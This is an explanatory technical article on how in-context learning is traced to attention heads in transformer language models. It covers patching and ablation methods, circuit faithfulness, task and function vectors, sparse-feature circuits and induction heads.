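# Distributed task representations in in-context learning, and whether a small circuit can predict the behavior

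## In-context learning and how it is traced to attention heads

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task that it infers from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, big →", a capable model continues with "small". The word "antonym" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to infer from the three pairs that the task is to give opposites, and something inside it has to carry that information to the position where it predicts the next word.

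Researchers have traced in-context learning to attention heads, components that every modern language model has by the hundred. They first identified a handful of heads involved, and later dozens. If a task depends on only a few heads, measuring them might be enough to predict how the model will behave on a new prompt, including how strongly it will prefer a given answer, such as "small". If the task depends on hundreds, the prediction may fail, or it may still succeed given the right summary of their combined effect.

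### Inside a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector.

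Most layers hold two kinds of component. An attention head works across positions. It assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, mixes information from their residual streams in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. In the antonym prompt, the evidence about the task is at earlier positions and the model produces the answer at the last one, so attention heads must carry the information there. For this reason, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched only among heads for the components that carry this information. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that they studied closely, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads in total.

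After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

What makes it possible to ask about single heads at all is that their outputs add. At a given position, Todd and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ as

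$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer, $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$. Textbook descriptions of attention hide this sum, because they stack the heads' results end to end and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that cutting the matrix into one block per head gives the same numbers. Unrolled over all layers, the final residual stream is the original token vector plus everything that every head and MLP has written.

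The additivity stops at the final normalization, which divides the vector by its overall size, a quantity that all the components set jointly. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, work out what survives. They studied models of three to four billion parameters that label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", but the identity holds for any pair of answers. Let $w$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "small" relative to "big", $e$ the original token vector, and $\rho$ the size of the final residual stream. Then

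$$\text{logit(small)} - \text{logit(big)} = \frac{w\cdot e + \sum_i w\cdot a_i + \sum_l w\cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

For any one prompt, $\rho$ is a fixed number, so each component contributes a definite share of the logit difference. Probabilities can't be divided among components this way, because the effect of a given change in logit difference depends on the starting probability. In a choice between two words, one extra unit of logit difference (a nat) raises the favored word's probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. Researchers therefore tend to choose logits or log-probabilities as their readout, the quantity they use to score an answer.

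The sum describes a computation that has already run. Later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so removing a head also changes what the later components add to the sum.

### Two measures that can disagree

Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers when the prompt gives a few worked examples followed by a query, as the antonym prompt does. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples and a query.

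The token-loss difference can be measured without a task. Loss is the negative log-probability a model gives to the actual next token, and it tends to fall as a text goes on because the model has more context. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) subtracted the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th and averaged the result over many texts. Yin and Steinhardt flip the sign, so a higher number means a larger drop in loss from early tokens to late ones.

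Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy could measure different abilities. The 500th token of a news story may be easy to predict because a surname has already appeared, or because the subject is clear by then, and neither has much to do with inferring a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues accepted this drawback to get a measure that does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt then found that few-shot accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task. In models above 345 million parameters, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. A claim that a head drives in-context learning is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

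### Attribution, ablation and patching

Direct logit attribution treats each term in the sum above as a separate contribution. Projecting one head's output at the last position of the antonym prompt onto the "small"-over-"big" direction and dividing by $\rho$ gives the number of nats that the head directly added in favor of "small". *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) follows the usual convention of holding the normalization scale at its value from the ordinary run so that the contributions add up.

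Direct attribution credits whichever component wrote last, so a middle-layer head that writes something like "give the opposite" for later components to act on may get no credit. Gao and Gao give an example of this gap between credit and effect. When the correct label flipped, direct attribution assigned about a quarter of the resulting change to a group of upper-layer heads. In a separate experiment, copying the outputs of twenty such heads from one version of a prompt into the other was enough to produce sixty percent of the change.

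Ablation removes a component's output and measures the effect, for example by removing one head's output on a batch of antonym prompts and counting how many answers become wrong. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of prompts.

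Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set determines what the experiment tests. If a head's output is averaged over antonym prompts alone, the average retains the information that the task is antonyms, because all the prompts share it. Averaging over many tasks removes most of that information. Wang and colleagues faced the same issue with a task about repeated names, so they computed their averages over sentences in which no name repeats.

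A small effect from ablating one head is weak evidence that the head is idle. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two heads do the same job, removing one has little effect unless the other is removed too. Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copied the answer in their task, and the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

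Activation patching is more selective, since the replacement comes from another prompt that differs in one chosen way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a run on a clean prompt, a run on a corrupted prompt, and a third run in which a chosen activation is copied from one to the other. For antonyms, the corrupted prompt can pair the same words wrongly ("hot → short, tall → late, early → cold, big →"). Todd and colleagues averaged a head's output over correct prompts, inserted that average into a run on a shuffled prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

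Patching activations in only one direction can miss heads that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish denoising, which moves clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores the behavior, from noising, which moves corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks it. If the answer requires both head A and head B, corrupting A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone does not repair it. If either head is enough, restoring A alone repairs the answer, but corrupting A alone does no harm because B still works.

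Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. On queries that GPT-J answers correctly with ten correctly labeled examples, it still got 39% right across six tasks when the labels were shuffled, against 5.5% with no examples. Shuffling evidently leaves a lot of information intact, probably including what sort of word the answer should be, and a head that carries only that information would score close to zero.

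### Circuits and the tests they have to pass

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behavior. In the standard example, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 heads. To run the circuit alone, they mean-ablated the heads outside it and left the MLPs in place.

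A set of components is sufficient for a behavior if restoring or keeping that set is enough to produce it, and necessary if the behavior fails without it. Neither property implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often patch a set, see the output change, and describe the set as *the* mechanism, even though a different set might have worked equally well. Sufficiency can also be easy to achieve. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching in a late component from a clean run can restore the behavior while all the earlier components are still corrupted, because the late component has already received their clean output.

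Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior. Researchers usually report it as a ratio, here as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{fully ablated score}}{\text{full-model score} - \text{fully ablated score}}$$

Suppose the margin in favor of "small" is 2.0 nats in the full model, 1.4 in the circuit alone, and 0.5 with everything ablated. The faithfulness is then (1.4 − 0.5)/(2.0 − 0.5), or 0.6. Subtracting the ablated score removes the part of the margin that is present even without the circuit.

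The ratio can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for one circuit and 3.48 for another, whose preference for the expected continuation was more than three times as strong as the full model's. This can happen when the omitted parts of the model reduce its preference for the answer. An average can also hide large misses on individual prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues list this among the measure's weaknesses, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict single answers.

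The score also depends on the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that it changes with seemingly minor choices: which replacement value to use, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to do so at every token position. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. In an extreme case, Gao and Gao replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages taken from ordinary text, and the circuit did about as badly as a random set of heads or no heads at all. When they used averages from matched prompts instead, they could distinguish the circuit from these baselines.

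A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing the model uses for the task. If a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel, and either can produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues test for completeness by removing the same subset $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ and comparing the average logit difference $F$. They require $|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$ to be small for every $K$. In the example, if $K$ is the mechanism that the circuit contains, removing it makes the circuit fail, while the model can still produce the answer with the other mechanism. Arora and colleagues use a simpler test in which they ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and compute the same ratio as for faithfulness. A perfect circuit then has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

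Minimality requires that every component in a circuit contribute to the behavior. Because a backup can hide the effect of removing a useful head, Wang and colleagues count a component as contributing if removing it has a large effect once some other set of components has also been removed.

Their own circuit did much better on some of these standards than on others. It recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, and it looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst subset, they found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, compared with a full-model score of 3.56. Testing every subset is infeasible even for 26 heads, so in practice a circuit counts as complete if nobody has yet found a subset with a large gap.

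### What "distributed" can mean

A task representation can be distributed over heads, layers, token positions or examples. When it is distributed over heads, many of them each add a part. Gao and Gao tested distribution over layers. In one of their models, adding a class signal to the label tokens at a single layer raised the preference for the right answer by 0.37 nats, while dividing the same total signal among four layers raised it by 0.56. Their account also involves distribution over token positions, since the class of each example is represented at that example's label, and heads at the last position collect this information from there. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studies distribution over examples by breaking a function vector (a sum of selected heads' average outputs that can make a model do the task) into contributions from individual examples. A representation may be distributed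 in one sense and concentrated in another. For example, the task could be represented entirely at the last token and still be the sum of a hundred heads' outputs.

A task representation can be distributed across many heads and still be easy to summarize. In Gao and Gao's main model, no head directly writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer, so a preference of 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads. About twenty middle-layer heads write each example's class into its label token, and none of them carries more than 5% of the effect. But their output lies along a single direction for each task, so one number, the distance along that direction, is enough to describe it. Conversely, a circuit of only two heads can be hard to summarize. If the answer depends on both heads being intact, a separate score for each won't give the effect of the pair.

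## Task vectors and function vectors

In 2023 two groups independently found that they could replace the examples in a prompt with a single vector, inserted into the residual stream, and still get the right answer much of the time. With an antonym vector in place, a model that sees only "big →" tends to continue with "small". One group copied the whole residual stream at one position, and the other added up the outputs of a few selected heads. Both results show that a compact vector can represent a task, but any number of heads could have produced that vector.

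### Copying one residual state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two steps. The model condenses the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$, and then applies that vector to the query $x$. If $T$ is the model's output on the full prompt, then

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The transformer architecture does not require this separation. At the last token, every layer can attend to both the examples and the query, so a model could compare the query with each example and copy the answer of the closest one without forming a $\theta$.

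To test the idea, they gave a model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy query, and recorded the residual stream at the final arrow after some layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, replaced the residual stream at the arrow after layer $L$ with the recorded vector, and ran the remaining layers. If the vector holds the task, the model should answer "Yellow". The dummy query keeps information about corn out of the vector, and the second prompt has no examples for the later layers to attend to. They chose $L$ by accuracy on a development set, and the best layer was always an intermediate one.

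Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy. With neither examples nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20% accuracy. Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-J got 68% of antonyms right with the vector, 78% with examples, and 43% with neither. On finding the next letter of the alphabet, it scored 100% with the vector and 86% with examples, but on converting letters to lowercase, it scored only 46% with the vector and 100% with examples. The smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, scored 26% on English-to-Spanish translation with the vector, down from 76% with examples.

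Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the vector determines the output when the prompt contains examples of a different task. When they gave past-tense examples in the prompt and inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers mostly used the vector even when they could have attended to the examples directly.

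The overwritten state contains everything the model had written at that position by layer $L$, so the experiment can't show which components wrote the task. Hendel and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. They also expected that harder tasks might need more than one vector, and later experiments supported this.

### Adding up selected heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar test. They averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of a run without examples, which produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the individual heads that carry the task:

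1. For each task $t$, run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, and average the output of every head at the last token. Call the average for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Run the model on 25 prompts per task with shuffled labels, and record the probability of the right answer $y$.
3. Repeat each of these runs once per head, replacing that head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in probability is the head's causal indirect effect on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$:

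$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

4. Average over the 25 shuffled prompts $\tilde p_{t,1}, \dots, \tilde p_{t,25}$ for each task $t$, and then over all $N$ tasks, to get the average indirect effect:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_{t,i})\right)$$

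5. Take the set $H$ of heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs on the task. The sum, $v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in H}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$, is the function vector.
6. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the model.

If "small" has a probability of 0.20 on a shuffled prompt and 0.25 after step 3, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.05. Because step 4 averages over tasks, every task uses the same heads, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. The score is a difference between two runs, but the vector has no baseline subtracted, so it also includes whatever the selected heads write regardless of the task.

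| Model | Heads in the model | Heads summed | Share | Layer of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 9 of 28 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | 14 of 40 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | 15 of 44 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 26 of 80 |

Todd and colleagues chose these head counts, which are weak evidence of how many heads a task needs. They stopped at ten for GPT-J because accuracy on most of 18 tasks leveled off around ten heads, though some tasks kept improving with more. For the larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to each model's total number of heads.

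Their main results cover six tasks, on queries that each model answers correctly when it has ten examples. Without examples, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. On shuffled prompts, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39% to 91%. In GPT-J, the averaged residual stream reached only 9.5% without examples but 79.5% on shuffled prompts. On 34 further tasks, the function vector gave 46% accuracy in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2 70B. It also worked in ordinary prose. When GPT-J completed sentences of the form 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55%.

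No single head comes close to this. The highest average indirect effect of any head was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Patching GPT-J's best head into a shuffled prompt raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average across tasks.

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a computation in the layers above it, and that the result depends on the query. Their argument uses antonyms. Suppose the function vector $v$ were a fixed step from one word to another, like the step from "France" to "Paris" in older work on word vectors. Adding $v$ to the vector for "big" would then give the vector for "small", and adding $v$ to "small" would give "big", so $2v$ would be zero and so would $v$. In line with their argument, the vector worked when they added it in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect in the late ones.

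"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" also tests whether a function vector does more than promote a set of likely output words. It compares the original vector with substitutes that promote the same words by the same amounts when decoded directly. On the antonym task, the original gave 48% accuracy, a substitute matching its top 100 words gave 5%, and one matching all 50,000 vocabulary entries gave 40%. On naming capitals, the full match gave only 29%, against 83% for the original. Promoting likely words therefore accounts for part of the vector's effect, and the size of that part depends on the task.

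### One vector can have many writers

Halfway through GPT-J, the residual stream at one position is a vector of 4,096 numbers that contains the summed output of 224 attention heads and 14 MLPs. When Hendel and colleagues copy such a state and the model performs the task, the task information could have come from two heads or two hundred.

The architecture therefore guarantees that a single vector exists. The discovery was that one such vector works on queries it has never been combined with. A model could have stored the task in a form that only worked with a particular query, or spread it over many positions so that no single state was enough. For many simple tasks, whatever the examples contribute can pass through one position at one layer. This is useful for summarizing or predicting behavior, but it doesn't show how many components add up to form the vector.

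Function vectors further narrow down which components write the task information, since the summed output of ten heads is enough for GPT-J to answer more than half of the queries correctly. GPT-J answers all of these queries correctly when given examples, so more than 40% of the answers are still missing. Because the ranking patches one head at a time, it may have missed heads that work only in combination. Ablation is needed to test whether the model needs the selected heads. The ten heads are also only one stage of the mechanism. Other components have to put task information at the earlier positions these heads read from, which are mostly the answers in the examples, and act on the vector afterwards.

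### Weighting every head

Adding up ten heads gives each of them a weight of one and the other 438 a weight of zero. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, instead learned a weight for every head. They built a separate vector for each layer,

$$v^t_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

and added each vector at its own layer. For GPT-J this means 448 weights $\omega_{\ell j}$. They left the model itself unchanged and trained the weights by gradient descent to raise the probability of the right answer on prompts with shuffled labels.

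They compared learned weights with earlier methods on 15 tasks, using prompts with no examples and prompts with five. Learned weights gave the highest accuracy in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and in 19 of them the lead over every other method was statistically significant. On prompts without examples, average accuracy over the 15 tasks works out at 41% for learned weights, 26% for the task vector of Hendel and colleagues and 24% for the function vector. These figures are lower than those of Todd and colleagues partly because they include queries that the model gets wrong even with examples. The gain over the function vector varied a lot by task. Accuracy rose from 29% to 66% on naming the company behind a product, but fell from 38% to 27% on picking out a location in a sentence.

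The heads outside the top ten probably carry some task information, but the learned method also inserts a vector at every layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra heads. Another method in the comparison, in-context vectors, builds one vector per layer from differences in the residual stream and doesn't weight heads at all. It averaged 31%, and Saglam and colleagues attribute its strength to the separate vectors for each layer. Some of the learned method's improvement over function vectors therefore likely comes from inserting a vector at every layer.

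The weights don't help in counting the heads that contribute, and Saglam and colleagues found no meaningful pattern in them. They drew the starting weights from a standard normal distribution and used no penalty to push unneeded weights toward zero, so a head that contributes nothing could keep its random starting weight. The final weights all lay between −3 and 3, a range that also contains 99.7% of draws from a standard normal distribution.

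They also tested the method on numerical tasks, in which a small transformer with 96 heads infers a function from input-output pairs. Its predictions got worse when prompts were longer than those it had seen in training. Function vectors helped somewhat on linear functions, and in-context vectors made the predictions worse. Learning 96 weights reduced the error almost to its level at the training length, while a standard fine-tuning method that adjusted about 196,000 parameters did not notably improve the predictions. On long prompts, the heads' outputs evidently still contained information about the function that the model was not using.

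### Training the vector directly

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector directly instead of extracting it from attention heads or examples. They added it to the residual stream of a prompt without examples and adjusted its entries by gradient descent until the model gave the right answers. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vector averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 37.8% for the task vector, 37.3% for the function vector, and just under 80% for ordinary prompts with eight examples.

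The trained vector also worked in places where the extracted ones failed. It still gave 78% when inserted at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, while both extracted vectors gave less than 3%. It kept much of its effect in late layers too.

These results show how much a single vector can do, but it's less clear what they show about in-context learning. A trained vector that gives higher accuracy than the examples can't just summarize what the model learned from them, because training added information. The gap of 46 percentage points might mean that extraction loses much of the task, or that training adds information the model never represents when it reads examples, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. A transfer test suggests that some of the information added by training is the set of permitted answers. A vector trained on one true-or-false dataset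 scored 46% on another with the same two labels and at most 1.3% on the five remaining datasets. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector encodes the task, and a vector can even pass the usual checks while encoding a different task.

A trained vector is the extreme case of a compact vector because no head writes it, though many heads read it. Once a vector $\theta$ is in the residual stream, each later head multiplies it by two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what the head writes in response. Yang and colleagues summed the products $W_O^\top W_V\theta$ over all later heads, rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$, and inserted it in place of $\theta$. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, so the vector seems to act largely through attention heads. They then ranked the later heads by how strongly the probability of the right answer depended on each head's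 output, and set the outputs of the top 10% to zero. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed a random 10%. If the vector is inserted at the middle of a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 10% of the later heads is about fifty.

Yang and colleagues also explain differently why function vectors fail in late layers. Todd and colleagues took the failure as a sign that the vector triggers nonlinear computation. On a sentiment dataset, Yang and colleagues fitted a single matrix that maps a vector inserted at a given layer to the resulting change in the final residual stream. A substitute vector constructed from that matrix matched the original's accuracy in most layers. For early layers, the matrix mainly rotates the vector toward the directions that raise the logits of the labels, and for late layers it mainly stretches the vector. On this account, an extracted vector fails late in the model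 because it still points in a direction suited to the middle layers and too few layers remain to rotate it. This is compatible with the argument about antonyms, because a linear map can raise the logits of "positive" and "negative" together, but the choice between them still has to depend on the query.

### Choosing other heads and leaving them in place

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) separately varied how they selected heads and where they inserted the heads' outputs. They used instructions such as "Find the antonym" instead of examples, so their results may not carry over fully to few-shot prompts. They tested three models of three to eight billion parameters on 47 tasks, using the top 20 heads in each model, or 2–3.5% of the total.

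For selection, they compared the average indirect effect with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score of the answer and passes it backward through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. It resembles an ordinary gradient but has special rules for operations that make gradients noisy. They scored each head by the relevance of its attention from the last token to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city":

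$$\rho^h = \sum_{j\in J}\max\big(R(A^h_{S,j}\mid y),\,0\big)$$

Here $J$ is the set of task-defining words, $A^h_{S,j}$ is head $h$'s attention from the last position $S$ to word $j$, and $R$ is the relevance of that attention to the answer $y$.

Relevance propagation was about 500 times faster than patching on average, because it scores all the heads on a prompt with one forward and one backward pass, while patching needs a separate run for each head. The heads it selected also gave higher accuracy in every model, by up to 19.4 percentage points. This accuracy advantage depended on using the same 20 heads for all tasks. When Pham and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, patching did about as well.

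The two methods picked sets of 20 heads with only a few in common, all in the middle layers. A high score under one method is therefore weak evidence that a head belongs to a unique set that carries the task. If each set can make the model perform the task, the task information is available from more than 20 heads.

In a second comparison, which bears on what a single vector leaves out, Pham and colleagues used the same heads and average outputs in two ways. They either summed the outputs and added the sum at the best single layer, or inserted each output where its head normally writes. Separate insertion was more accurate in every model and with both ways of choosing heads, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

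Summing discards the layer at which each output enters. Suppose one selected head is in layer 8 and another in layer 20, and the sum goes in at layer 14. The first head's output now skips the layers from 9 to 14 that would normally act on it, and the second passes through six layers that it would normally bypass. If the matrix $J_\ell$ describes, to a first approximation, how a small change after layer $\ell$ alters the final residual stream, then the two procedures produce the changes

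$$\text{separate: } \sum_h J_{\ell_h}\bar a_h \qquad\qquad \text{summed: } J_\ell \sum_h \bar a_h$$

where $\ell_h$ is the layer of head $h$. They agree when all the heads are close to layer $\ell$ or when the layers in between change little. The rotation that Yang and colleagues measured suggests that those layers can change a good deal.

Summing does not always hurt performance, however. Todd and colleagues had already tried separate insertion in GPT-J, with few-shot tasks and their ten heads. On prompts without examples, separate insertion did worse than the summed vector on translation into French, better on the past tense, and about the same on the other four tasks. Their heads cluster in the early-middle layers, so summing moved most of the outputs only a short way. The two results are compatible if the harm from summing grows with the spread of the heads over layers, but neither study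 varied that spread directly.

Accuracy also understates the effect of these vectors, because it counts only the top answer and not how much the behavior changed. Of the 41 antonyms that one of Pham and colleagues' models still got wrong, 26 were cases where it had produced a synonym of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil", or a prefix such as "un" that could begin a valid antonym. Todd and colleagues saw something similar in French. For "wolf", the function vector didn't make "loup" the top answer, but it raised the log-probability of its first token, "lou", by 6.3.

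### Sparse features instead of heads

A task vector can also be broken into directions, without regard to which heads wrote them. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, did this with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i w_i d_i$$

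where $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, called features, and most of the weights $w_i$ are zero. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it has a large weight.

They worked mainly with Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers, and obtained task vectors by averaging the residual stream at the arrows in few-shot prompts, usually at layer 12. When they ran these vectors through the autoencoder, it returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector had a weaker effect than the original. This is partly because an average over many prompts doesn't look like any single activation the autoencoder was trained on.

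Their remedy, task vector cleaning, starts from the autoencoder's weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step it builds a vector $v_w$ from the current weights, adds it to prompts without examples, and measures the loss on the right answers. It then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log P(y \mid x, v_w) + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

where the second term penalizes large weights and drives most of them to zero. Across several models of up to nine billion parameters, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect on the loss, and it often strengthened the effect.

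Many of the surviving features were easy to interpret. One antonym feature activates on the word "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In few-shot prompts, 90% of their total activation fell on the arrows, where the model is about to answer. Adding one of these features to a prompt without examples reproduced part of the task vector's effect. Most features helped only one task or a few related ones. Tasks that involved translating into English shared a general translation feature and needed a second feature for the language. A ranking of heads wouldn't reveal this shared structure, because one head can write many directions.

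Cleaning has the same weakness as training a vector directly, though in milder form. It selects features because they lower the loss, but the model may rely on other features when it reads real examples, so evidence from ordinary few-shot runs is important. In these runs, Kharlapenko and colleagues found a second group, task-detection features, with 97% of their activation on the answers in the examples. When they removed the detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed, the matching execution features became much weaker on most tasks. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for putting a verb in its "-ing" form.

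Their circuits show most clearly that a task vector can be compact even when the mechanism is not. They searched for the features that matter across layers 10 to 17, counting a feature on arrows and the same feature on answers as separate nodes. A cleaned task vector needs only a handful of features at one layer, but a circuit needed 500 nodes to reach an average faithfulness of 0.6 on new prompts from the same tasks. When they ablated only in layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes were enough for the same score.

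## Induction heads and function-vector heads as models grow

Induction heads were the leading explanation of in-context learning before anyone had extracted a function vector. The same models contain both induction heads and function-vector heads, and their relative importance changes with model size. Most detailed circuit studies use small models, so their findings may not show which heads, or how many, explain the behavior of a model a hundred times larger.

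### The induction mechanism

Take the text "Ada Byron wrote, Ada" and suppose that each word is a single token. A model with no stored knowledge of the name can still guess the next word from the earlier text, using two heads in different layers:

1. At "Byron", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about "Ada" into the residual stream. The stream at "Byron" now holds a record of the token before it.
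2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose stream holds a record of a preceding "Ada". It therefore attends to "Byron", and its output raises the logit of "Byron".

The induction head depends on what the previous-token head wrote in a lower layer, so Elhage and colleagues, who first described the pair, found it in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models. Because the procedure works for any two tokens, including random ones, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit.

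Yin and Steinhardt turned the attention half of this definition into a score. They drew 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$, repeated them as $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$, and added up, for each head $h$, the attention from every token in the second copy to the token after its match in the first:

$$\text{induction score}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_h(r'_i,\, r_{i+1})$$

Here $\alpha_h(s, t)$ is the head's attention from token $s$ to token $t$. The score is the sum averaged over 1,000 sequences and divided by the total attention, so it runs from 0 to 1. A head that always puts 60% of its attention on the right token scores 0.6. The score doesn't measure what the head writes, so a head can score high without copying anything.

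Literal copying would give the wrong answer on the antonym prompt. The last token is an arrow, and the tokens after the earlier arrows are "cold", "short" and "late". An induction head attends to these tokens and promotes them, but the right answer, "small", is not in the prompt. Function-vector (FV) heads also attend mostly to the answers in the examples, so a head could plausibly score well as both an induction head and an FV head even if copying doesn't help with the task.

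### The original claim

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Copying exact repetitions can't explain that much, so they suggested that induction heads in large models also do a looser kind of matching. Such a head attends to an earlier token *similar* to the current one and raises the probability of something similar to what followed it. This could in principle help with translation or classification.

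"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early phase, and most of the difference in loss between early and late tokens in the context appeared in the same phase. When the architecture was changed so that induction heads formed at a different time, the loss difference also appeared at that time. Removing induction heads from trained small models greatly reduced the loss difference.

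"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" graded its evidence by model type. In small attention-only models, it found strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, it found strong causal evidence that they contribute, but only medium evidence that they account for most of it. In large models, the evidence that they account for most of it was medium and correlational. The paper measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between later and earlier tokens in the context. It used a few few-shot tasks as illustrations, but did not measure how much few-shot accuracy depended on induction heads.

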